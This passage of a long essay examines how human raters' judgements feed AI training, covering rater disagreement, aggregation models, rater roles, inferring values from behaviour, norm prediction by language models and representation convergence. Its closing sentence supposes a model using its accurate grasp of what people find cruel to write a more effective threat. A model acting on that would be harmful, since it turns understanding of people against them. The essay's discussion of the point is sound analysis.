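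The gap doesn't show how strongly people feel, either. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) imagine two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each have 60 percent approval. On a finer scale, opinions about abortion might cluster at the two extremes and opinions about traffic near the middle. Developers would learn more from a finer scale, but they still couldn't tell whether a split concerns facts or values, because foragers who had learned from two conflicting guidebooks could also give a mushroom extreme and opposite ratings.

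In practice, developers often collect only one rater's choice for each pair of replies, so they never see how raters would split. To test how well a popular reward model predicts that split, Padmakumar and colleagues asked three people to estimate, for 150 pairs, how many people out of ten would prefer each reply. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the question had a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. The test was small and relied on three people's guesses about other people's preferences, but it suggests that the formula works less well where people can reasonably differ.

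### What a rater is for

Coyne argues that developers rarely say what they want raters to contribute, and distinguishes three possible roles. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. They may supply *evidence*, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may hold *authority*, so their decision counts because of whom they represent.

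The roles have different consequences when a designer disagrees with the raters. Suppose she thinks a joke about a religious festival is harmless, but most raters call it harmful. If their job is to extend her judgement, they have got it wrong and she can overrule them. If they are supplying evidence, she has a reason to change her mind, though she may have better evidence of her own. If they hold authority, she has a reason to change the chatbot even if she still thinks they are mistaken, much as an official has a reason to apply a law she voted against.

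A single rater has no such authority over a company. Coyne suggests that a group could gain it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the company agreed to accept their decisions. The group would then work like a small legislature.

Each role also requires a different way of running the ratings:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
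|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who tend to agree with the designers | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own answers | Majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement between raters | Majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about attitudes | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Don't expect agreement | Keep the proportions |
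| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Don't expect agreement | Whatever procedure is fair |

Using agreement to check evidence about facts is the weakest entry, since raters who share a misleading guidebook will agree even when they are wrong. A better check would include some questions that specialists have answered independently of the raters, such as questions about mushrooms that a laboratory has tested.

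Some of the roles also conflict. A company might recruit a cross-section of the public as representatives, then dismiss those who often disagree with its staff. The remaining raters would no longer represent the public, and their agreement with the staff would only reflect how the company selected them.

### Two early projects and current practice

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project is Coyne's clearest example of raters who extend the designers' judgement. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time, and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

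Anthropic's researchers took another approach that year, leaving "helpful" and "harmless" undefined. They said they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They didn't select raters for agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne classes this as evidence. But a crowd can only average out its errors if its members are answering the same question. One rater may have taken "harmless" to mean safe, another polite and another legal. Coyne calls this problem fragmentation and finds it in many projects, including InstructGPT, whose raters had to make sure replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without being told by whose standard.

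Companies now put more weight on written rules. *SpecEval (2025)* describes how Anthropic trains its models against a "constitution" of principles, while OpenAI uses a detailed document called the Model Spec. In constitutional training, a language model does much of the rating by applying the principles to possible replies. Coyne argues that the designers' judgement enters through the principles they choose, while the language model relies on human writing to decide what a word such as "cruel" covers. Human judgements therefore still influence training, partly through the writing of people who did not know they were rating anything.

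OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) shows what role the public can have in such a system. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of several prompts according to their own preferences. OpenAI had a language model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed with it most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI then internally reviewed the changes that these disagreements suggested, adopting some, postponing some and rejecting others.

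In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about attitudes while OpenAI kept the authority. The 80 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably affected how the model applied the Spec, so some of the agreement may exist because the model had already learned what people like.

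OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) is fairly open about who sets the rules for the company's models. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final version, considering public feedback among other things. OpenAI says the Spec often has to address questions with no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on. That is a good reason to publish the rules, but it doesn't explain why a company's staff should choose between the answers.

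Coyne warns that a company could describe its raters as experts or representatives while keeping control of the results. If the chatbot then caused harm, the raters would appear to share the blame. A company that openly uses raters to extend its own judgement at least remains clearly responsible.

### Why raters disagree

A developer who sees a 70–30 split could begin by asking the same raters again. If the split comes entirely from momentary noise, so that every rater has a 70 percent chance of choosing A each time, about 42 percent of them (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) will change their answer. If instead 70 raters firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, nobody will.

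Real raters fall in between. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites research in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. Under the same assumptions, noise that caused this much inconsistency would produce a split of only about 85–15. A 70–30 split on such a task therefore probably includes some stable disagreement. But repeating the question can't show whether that disagreement is about values, because foragers with conflicting guidebooks would also give the same answers each time.

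Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a fuller analysis, which treats a label as an imperfect measurement:

label = true answer + item difficulty + rater tendency + momentary noise

A blurred photograph is difficult for every rater. A strict rater may call too many comments harmful, and a tired one may press the wrong button. For a right-or-wrong label, a model adds terms for these effects to get a score, then uses a function such as the logistic function to turn the score into the probability that the rater gives the correct label.

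This version assumes that each item has one true answer. Chew and colleagues allow for several by adding a term for how each rater understands each item. For example, two raters might both notice that a remark is sarcastic but consistently disagree about whether sarcasm is offensive.

One study used 500 pairs of sentences to test whether a real task behaves as if it had one right answer or several. Four raters decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and explained each decision. The answer can be unclear even for simple sentences. For example, "some of the guests left early" doesn't strictly imply that some stayed, but many people would assume so. Two months later, the same raters judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was.

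Chew and colleagues then estimated what determined whether a judge accepted a label. If the task has one truth, most of the variation in acceptance should come from difficult items. If it has several, the variation should depend largely on the people, and particular pairs of raters should regularly accept or reject each other's reasoning.

| Source of variation in acceptance | Estimated variance |
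|---|---|
| Who was judging | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pairing of rater and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |

They concluded that the task fits several truths better than one, which seems too strong. Raters were the largest source of variation, but this may only mean that some were stricter than others. Variation between pairings is the most direct sign of different interpretations, yet items accounted for four times as much variation. The 16 pairings also include each rater judging their own earlier work, and people may accept their own reasoning more readily than other people's. With only four raters, all of these estimates are rough.

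Another result gives the raters better support. The odds that they later rejected their own label were about a third lower for ambiguous items than for others. They seem to have settled on a reading that made sense to them, even where other raters chose a different one.

Chew and colleagues accept that stable patterns don't prove that a task has several truths. Two raters might agree because they rely on the same misleading shortcut, such as counting the words the sentences share. Or specialists and beginners might form separate groups, with only the specialists right. The test can therefore show that disagreement has a structure, but not what causes it.

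Most datasets have too few raters even for that. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values (2026)* examined a dataset in which three raters per post had to distinguish hate speech from merely offensive language. It notes that a two-to-one vote could reflect a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post. Having so few raters can also hide disagreement. If a community is divided 70–30, three raters picked at random will be unanimous 37 percent of the time, and their majority will side with the community's minority 22 percent of the time.

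In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used sentence pairs with 100 ratings each to estimate how many raters are enough. A model that learned from all the ratings was much better at recognising which items divide people than one that learned only from majority verdicts. The model gained about half of this improvement with three ratings per item and 89 percent with 20.

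### When a minority looks incompetent

More raters don't help if the method of combining their judgements assumes that when raters disagree, one side must be wrong. Kohli shows this by applying Dawid and Skene's model to two sets of chatbot conversations that large, varied groups of people had rated as safe or unsafe. The model infers a correct label for each item and each rater's error rates.

The model was more than 99 percent confident about 92 percent of the conversations in one set and 98 percent in the other. It attributed much of the disagreement to raters who could hardly tell when a conversation was safe. It estimated that they recognised an unsafe conversation about 80 percent of the time, but a safe one only 50 to 61 percent of the time.

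A calculation shows how a sizeable minority can disappear. Suppose raters call 80 percent of unsafe conversations unsafe and 55 percent of safe ones safe, and five conversations in six are unsafe. If 15 out of 20 raters call a conversation unsafe, the odds that it is unsafe are:

5 × (0.80/0.45)¹⁵ × (0.20/0.55)⁵ ≈ 178 to 1

A quarter of the raters thought the conversation was safe, but the model gives that view a probability of about 0.6 percent. This would be a reasonable use of the evidence if the question were whether a mushroom is poisonous and the raters' errors were independent. But if the question is whether a joke goes too far, the model is treating a minority opinion as a series of mistakes.

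Kohli calls the minority's disagreement legitimate, but the ratings alone can't establish that. Kohli compared the model with the full distribution of ratings, so the results show that the model departs from what people said. Kohli accepts that the raw proportions aren't necessarily objectively correct. Some conversations may have contained dangerous advice that a quarter of the raters missed. Whether the model was correcting mistakes or removing differences of opinion depends on what each conversation was about.

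### Teaching raters how to answer

Developers can also try to reduce disagreement beforehand by telling raters how to judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested how well this works in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants compared short journeys by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The vehicle lost one point for each move, and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal.

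There are at least two reasonable ways to compare such journeys. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. In one journey it moves three steps away and collects two coins, and in the other it moves three steps towards the goal.

| | Points so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal, with two coins | −1 | 40 |
| Towards the goal | −3 | 44 |

A rater who counts the points scored so far will prefer the journey with the coins, while one who looks for good decisions will prefer the other. Both want the vehicle to score as highly as possible, but a learning program that assumes the wrong method of judging will infer the wrong goal from their choices.

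The researchers tried to lead participants towards one method or the other. Showing them the relevant number for each journey worked for both methods, even though nobody told them to use it. Training them to calculate the number also worked for both. When participants had to apply their training in a different game, only those who had learned to count the points so far showed a clear effect. The researchers suspect that the other calculation had tired people out.

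Changing the question had smaller effects. Some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant shift. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question designed to encourage one method significantly moved people towards a different one. These groups had only nine or ten people each, so the study could easily have missed modest effects.

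In most of the experiments, people who followed the assumed method more closely also gave the program better information about the game's scoring. But participants trained to count the points scored so far followed the method well, and the program still learned comparatively poor scoring rules from them. Getting raters to follow an assumed method more closely therefore does not guarantee that an AI system will learn what they value.

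The researchers could discover this because they had set the scoring themselves and taught it to the participants, so they had a true answer to compare with what the program learned. A developer who asks raters whether a joke is harmful has no such answer. If the raters agree more after training, they may have become more accurate, or they may only have learned the developer's rule.

One way to tell whether raters' agreement reflects the world or a convention is to give two groups different instructions that seem equally sensible. Suppose one group learns to identify death caps by the colour of their spores and the other by a chemical test for amatoxins. If both methods are sound, the groups should reach the same answers. But if one group learns to judge a rude joke by what the speaker intended and the other by how a listener might feel, each group may become more consistent while the two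 groups' answers move further apart. In that case the instructions have created much of the agreement within each group, and the developer is measuring a convention it set up among the raters.

Such a convention is fine if the company wants a consistent house rule, as when a newspaper tells its editors how to spell "judgement". But the company misleads people if it presents the result as what the public finds harmful. Instructions can still improve a survey of attitudes if they only clarify the question, for example by explaining that "offensive" refers to the words and not to the political opinion they express.

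If developers don't tell raters what their judgements should stand for, raters may decide for themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who knew they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow. These raters were setting norms rather than reporting their judgements, whether or not the developers had asked them to.

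### A dose, a swear word and a joke

Suppose someone with a hangover asks a chatbot how much paracetamol they can take. The reply recommends 8 grams a day and includes a swear word and a joke about the night before. A developer who asks raters "Is this reply harmful?" is asking about the dose, the swearing and the joke in a single question.

The dose is twice the usual daily maximum for an adult and could destroy the person's liver, whatever the raters think. The developer should ask pharmacists or, better still, check the dose against a medical reference.

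To judge the swear word, the developer needs a sample of raters from among the people who will use the chatbot. Some of them should know the relevant slang well, since Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which community members and academics labelled gang-related language differently.

Coyne thinks questions of tone have no objectively correct answer, and a company has a reasonable claim to decide how its own product talks. When raters judge jokes, they can therefore extend the company's judgement, perhaps while also providing some evidence of what customers like. Coyne gives raters authority mainly over political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The election result is a fact, but the public may deserve a say in whether the chatbot declines to answer.

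Coyne therefore recommends separate ratings for separate qualities. The strongest objection is that harm often depends on how the qualities combine. A joke may make a reader take a dose warning less seriously. A correct maximum dose can be dangerous to give someone who has just said they want to die. Raters who each saw only one aspect of the reply would miss both problems, so developers would still need some people, preferably with clinical experience, to judge whole conversations.

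They would also have to weigh the parts against each other, and the rewards don't determine the weights. Suppose one reply gives a safe dose and swears, while another gives a dangerous dose politely. If 70 percent of ordinary raters recognise the safer dose, the first reply gets an advantage of 0.85 for safety. If 95 percent prefer the polite wording, the second gets an advantage of 2.94 for politeness. Adding the two with equal weight puts the dangerous reply ahead by about 2.1.

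Using pharmacists as raters would improve the result. If 99 percent of them chose the safer dose, its advantage would rise to 4.6 and the safe reply would win. But the numbers would still measure agreement instead of importance. If 99.9 percent of raters preferred a reply without a spelling mistake, the advantage of correct spelling would be 6.9, which would outweigh that of a dose that is safer for the patient's liver.

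Coyne replies that a single overall rating also contains weights, which the raters apply without stating them. This is true and a good reason to prefer separate ratings, because people can at least inspect and criticise an explicit weight. Coyne adds that the designers, people with relevant evidence, or representatives of the public can choose the weights. That is less helpful, since someone first has to decide which of these groups should choose.

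In the dose example, a developer could avoid weighing safety against other qualities by rejecting any reply with dangerous medical advice and using the other ratings only to choose among the rest. But almost any advice about medicines carries some risk, so this rule needs a cut-off for how much risk is acceptable. Pharmacists can estimate how many people a reply would injure, but they have no special authority to decide how many injuries are acceptable in return for useful advice. A developer who wanted the public to decide would have to ask people about that trade-off directly. OpenAI's survey could not have shown what the public would decide because, as the company notes, participants compared replies without weighing one principle against another.

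## Can human values be read off what people write and do?

Developers could try to infer people's values from their behaviour instead of asking them about trade-offs. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, uses a program to search for the goals that would make people's observed choices sensible. But people often choose badly, so the program also has to estimate how well they pursue their goals.

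### The same behaviour from opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine both what a person values and how they act on those values. They model a person as a reward function R, which gives how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into behaviour, including mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

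Suppose Maria always joins the back of the queue at her bakery. Here are three explanations:

| What Maria values | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the back: 1. Pushing in: 0 | Takes the option with the highest value | Joins the back |
| Joining the back: −1. Pushing in: 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value | Joins the back |
| Nothing | Joins the back whatever she values | Joins the back |

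The last row fits Maria's behaviour whatever values we put in it, because a planner that ignores values can produce any behaviour. So if we assume nothing about Maria's planner, we can't infer anything about her values from her behaviour.

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the values and the planner. By this measure, the second row is about as simple as the first because it only reverses two signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell Maria's values from their exact opposite.

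They also argue, without quite proving it, that a sensible account of a real person would be more complicated than any row in the table, because it would have to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Program length depends on the programming language, which is the problem of "green" and "grue" again. Someone could design a language in which the right account was shortest, but they would already need to know which account was right.

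### Why is she queuing?

In practice, nobody thinks Maria is trying to get the worst outcome. We would want to know whether she queues out of fairness, habit or fear of disapproval. She would join the back of an ordinary queue for any of these reasons, but two unusual situations would distinguish between them.

In one case, she arrives before the bakery opens and finds nobody there, only a line of bags that other customers have left to keep their places. In the other, she is in a clinic where people sit anywhere. The man next to her arrived first but wrongly thinks she did, and the nurse asks who is next.

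| Motive | Line of bags | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Puts her bag at the back | Tells the man to go first |
| Habit | Puts her bag at the back | Goes first, because there is no line to trigger the habit |
| Fear of disapproval | Puts her bag at the front | Goes first |

If Maria puts her bag at the back and lets the man go first, fairness is the best of the three explanations. But this conclusion assumes that she usually acts on her motives and believes that nobody will find out. Someone who feared disapproval might do the same if she imagined a hidden camera. We could test that too, but we would need similar assumptions to interpret the result. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof allows for every such test, because it assumes the observer knows what Maria would do in any situation.

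People nevertheless often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational. If that is right, our agreement about Maria's motive is another regularity in human judgement, which could come from shared physiology, convention or both. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so at least some of the assumptions seem to vary with culture.

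We can rule out the worst cases with the modest assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This excludes the Maria who always picks the lowest value, and makes the result less alarming than it sounds. Romney and colleagues needed much the same assumption to exclude a reversed answer key, and in both cases we can't confirm it from the data.

### Inferring one value from another

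Even a program with sensible assumptions would observe only a fraction of what people care about. Most people have never had to flee a scorpion in their bedroom, but they would rather not find one there. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that we can work out such values from other values. For example, we can be confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron whom we have never met wouldn't want the scorpion, because it threatens the cousin's health.

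On this view, many values are instrumental, which means that people hold them because of what they expect to follow. The value of an outcome *o* to someone is:

V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of *o*'s expected effects on other things the person values

Here *r*(*o*) is the value that *o* has for its own sake. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent, so its expected effect is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she also slightly dislikes needles, with *r* = −1, being vaccinated is worth 5 to her and she will probably have the injection. If she thought she was already immune, the expected effect would be 0 and she wouldn't have it.

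We can also infer desires from actions. If we see Miriam having the injection, we can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then that she would probably welcome a better vaccine that nobody has invented yet. A program that recorded only "Miriam likes being vaccinated" would have no basis for either inference.

This is a good answer to the objection that human values are too messy to predict, but it only partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann. It assumes that Miriam pursues her goals sensibly and that we know what she believes. If she always chose the worst option, the same injection would show that she wanted flu. It is also harder to infer what people value for its own sake, because no other value explains it.

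de Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do about values that rest on false beliefs. Suppose someone values smoking only because they think it is harmless. Better inference could tell the system that this person would give up if they knew the risks, but not whether it should fetch the cigarettes.

### Conduct instead of values

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, propose that we stop looking for a common set of values. They reject the idea that humanity has a hidden shared goal and that people disagree only because they have misunderstood something. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a well-known version of this idea in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and had matured longer in each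 other's company.

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think some disagreements would persist however much people argued. Societies hold together anyway through courts, manners, turn-taking and other ways of managing conflict. They therefore think an AI system should aim for *appropriate* conduct, which depends on the setting. A crude joke might suit a comedy-writing assistant but not a technical support line.

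They define a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, such as answering the phone with "hello". To test whether "hello" is a convention for someone, we imagine changing their memories so that everybody had always answered with "duck duck duck". If they would then answer that way too, it is a convention for them. This definition avoids Burge's objection to Lewis, since the isolated islanders' language would count as a convention by this test even though they have never heard of another language.

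A *sanction* is anything that conveys social approval or disapproval, such as a smile or a fine. A *norm* is behaviour that a community encourages through a widely shared pattern of sanctions, and this pattern is itself a convention. No one can change a norm alone.

On this approach, an AI system in the bakery would only need to detect that people there tut at anyone who pushes in. It wouldn't need to infer why Maria queues. This avoids much of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because tutting is public, but not all of it. The system still has to recognise a tut as disapproval, which requires an assumption about what the customers feel.

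Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the claim that rational people would eventually agree if they had enough time and information. They reject it even for questions of fact, because they see standards of evidence as norms that vary between communities.

This goes too far, because a mushroom affects people's livers in the same way even when their communities differ over what they accept as evidence that it is safe. Leibo and colleagues also separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, which seems to bring back most of the distinction they wanted to drop.

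Leibo and colleagues also argue that people can't tell which of their own rules other cultures would accept, because breaking any rule brings the same disapproval. Yet the Amish and Mennonite children whom Nucci and Turiel interviewed distinguished hitting from working on a Sunday. Leibo and colleagues consider Turiel's theory refuted, but the later evidence counts less against this distinction than against his broader claims.

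### Norms that are unjust

A community's norms can be both clear and terrible. Leibo and colleagues concede this, writing that there is "no neat mapping of 'appropriate' to 'morally good'", and give slavery as an example. They also cite research by Linda Babcock and others finding that women volunteer for thankless tasks at work, and are asked to do them, more often than men.

An AI assistant that had learned appropriate conduct on an American plantation in 1850 would presumably have helped to catch people who escaped. The enslaved people disapproved of slavery, but they could rarely punish anyone for it. A system that learned from sanctions would therefore have learned mainly from the slaveholders.

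Leibo and colleagues can reply that they want to divide decisions about AI among many overlapping authorities, including users, developers, platforms and regulators. They also think that searching for one true set of values risks letting one group impose its values on everyone else. That risk is real, but dividing authority protects victims only if they have some of that authority.

The proposal also relies on a value of its own. Leibo and colleagues call norms "pathological" when they damage "collective flourishing", but communities can disagree about what flourishing is and whose counts. The theory seems sound as a guide to manners, since deciding whether a support line should swear at customers doesn't require a theory of justice, but a community can't use it to find out that it has left someone out.

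### What models learn from text

People often write about right and wrong, so a language model might learn their norms without observing how they behave. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus. They asked 555 Americans to rate 50 scenarios each, from 0 for extremely inappropriate to 9 for extremely appropriate. They then asked GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model, to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

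The model's estimates explained 89 percent of the variation in the averages and were off by 0.68 points on average. No participant's ratings came as close. Three models from later in 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each came closer than at least 96 percent of the participants.

However, the models were predicting the average, while the participants were giving their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues' figures imply that individual ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Someone who knew every average but gave their own opinion would therefore miss the average by about 1.6 points. Strimling and colleagues argue that a rating is partly an estimate of a shared standard, which is plausible, but the comparison still gave the models an advantage. It shows that the models predict the norm very well, but it doesn't show that they predict it better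 than people can.

People gave reading in church an average score of 6.4, probably because they thought of hymn books and scripture, but GPT-4.5 gave it 2.7. All four models overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the cinema. Strimling and colleagues suggest this is because fiction often shows people kissing in cinemas and rarely shows anyone objecting.

The four models tended to overestimate the same scenarios. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged 0.49. The four are equivalent to only about 1.6 independent models, according to the formula for raters who share errors.

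Strimling and colleagues conclude that models can learn norms from language alone. This slightly overstates the case, since companies also train such models on raters' judgements, but most of what the models learn about norms on buses and in churches probably comes from text.

Models can reproduce some sensory judgements too. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues reported that GPT models' similarity judgements correlated with people's for colours, pitch, loudness, taste, consonants and the timbre of musical instruments. The models' answers about colour reproduced the colour wheel. GPT-4 also reproduced differences in how English and Russian speakers name colours.

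Newer evidence concerns objects more than sensations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study that used 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. People and two AI models were given three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The models' choices implied an arrangement of the objects much like the human one, with dimensions such as whether an object is related to animals and whether it has a fine pattern.

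A language model can learn the circle of hues without seeing because sighted people have written about colour. The circle comes largely from human physiology, and the two Russian words for blue come from convention, but a model can learn both from text in the same way. Its success shows that the regularity is in the text, but not how it got there. If most people wrote that boiling makes death caps safe, a model that predicted text well would learn that falsehood too.

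For some norms this hardly matters. A model that correctly predicts what Americans think of reading in church has more or less found the American norm.

### Are models converging on reality?

Some researchers think that models learn more than the habits of the people who wrote their training data. A model turns each word or picture it receives into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In most models, the list for "cat" is closer to the one for "kitten" than to the one for "lorry". In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared these distances across models and found that the distances in language models and vision models become more alike as the models get larger, even though one kind learns from text and the other from images. They propose that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

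Their reasoning starts from how often things occur together, which they measure as:

log [P(*a* and *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

Suppose dogs appear in 10 percent of scenes, leads in 5 percent, and both in 4 percent. If they appeared independently, both would appear in 0.5 percent of scenes, so they occur together eight times as often as they would by chance. If every scene produced exactly one photograph and one sentence, the photographs and the sentences would both contain this ratio. A vision model and a language model that captured all such ratios would then arrange dogs, leads and everything else in the same way.

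This is the realist argument about categories again, with models in place of people.

But some of the convergence may come from how researchers measure it. Larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches, and when *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared (as explained in Landau and Keren, *The Concept of Representation in ML*, 2026). Models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours. For example, two models might both place "cat" next to "kitten" but disagree about how far cats are from lorries.

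Similarity between models may also come from their shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models using a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Trained models scored 0.612 on average. Untrained versions, whose settings were still random, scored 0.864. The untrained models had learned nothing about reality, so their similarity must have come from their common architecture and from receiving the same inputs. They also scored higher than the trained models on a measure based on close neighbours, 0.592 to 0.435.

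Elsewhere Usama and Chang give the trained models scores of 0.83 on problems that most of them solved and 0.90 on problems that most of them failed, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.612. If the higher scores are the fairer comparison, untrained models weren't clearly more alike. Even if untrained models were more alike, trained models could resemble each other for a different reason. Untrained models might place two sentences together because both end in the same word, and trained models because both are about dogs.

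The scores of 0.83 and 0.90 suggest that models were more alike when they were wrong. The pattern was clear for science questions and questions about common misconceptions, but it reversed for mathematics. Usama and Chang say their results limit the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it.

The best recent evidence for something like the hypothesis is in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy propose that models share a structure of objects and attributes, such as a lemon being yellow, sour and a fruit. When they used a second program to extract such attributes from the models' representations, the attributes usually matched across models better than the representations did. Models also agreed more about common words than rare ones. We would expect this if each model were estimating the same pattern from limited data, and shared architecture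 doesn't obviously explain it.

The pattern could still exist only in the data and not in the world they describe. Ramidi and Scharp point out that the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have almost the same neighbours, including the words for "serpent" and "monster", even though dragons don't exist. They suggest the simpler explanation that people everywhere experience the world in similar ways, and that their words, pictures and recordings reflect this.

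Stories about dragons are part of reality too, and models represent them correctly. But if we count them, "reality" includes whatever people habitually say, and we can no longer use convergence to tell whether a judgement reflects the world or a convention.

### From mushrooms to cruelty

If the hypothesis is right about ordinary objects, photographs of mushrooms and sentences about them lead to the same arrangement because mushrooms caused both. Cameras don't learn a community's conventions, so the match is some evidence that the arrangement isn't just a habit among writers.

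A photograph can show a man hitting a dog and the dog cowering, but it doesn't directly record that the act is wrong. A vision model might group the photograph with other pictures of cruelty, and a language model might group the word "cruel" with the word "wrong". Both models get the judgement that the man is doing wrong from people, who write the captions, choose what to photograph and appear in the pictures looking horrified. A realist may well be right that the dog's suffering is visible and makes the act wrong, but the models' agreement isn't evidence that the suffering makes it wrong.

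If a hundred models were trained only on what free citizens of ancient Athens wrote, they would probably converge on treating slavery as normal, and the larger ones might converge more closely. A hundred models trained on modern writing would converge on condemning it. Each set would accurately reflect the views of its own writers, but the agreement within either set would not show which writers were right.

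A better test would use writing from societies that had never been in contact. If models trained separately on each society's texts ranked acts in the same moral order, convention would be an unlikely explanation. But the match still wouldn't show that the shared order reflected independent moral facts, because Street's evolutionary account also predicts it, as does the functional view that societies share problems.

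A model can also represent people's values accurately without acting on them. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed Maria knows exactly what is worth doing and uses that knowledge to choose the worst option. Similarly, a model that accurately represents what people find cruel can use that information to comfort someone or to write a more effective threat.
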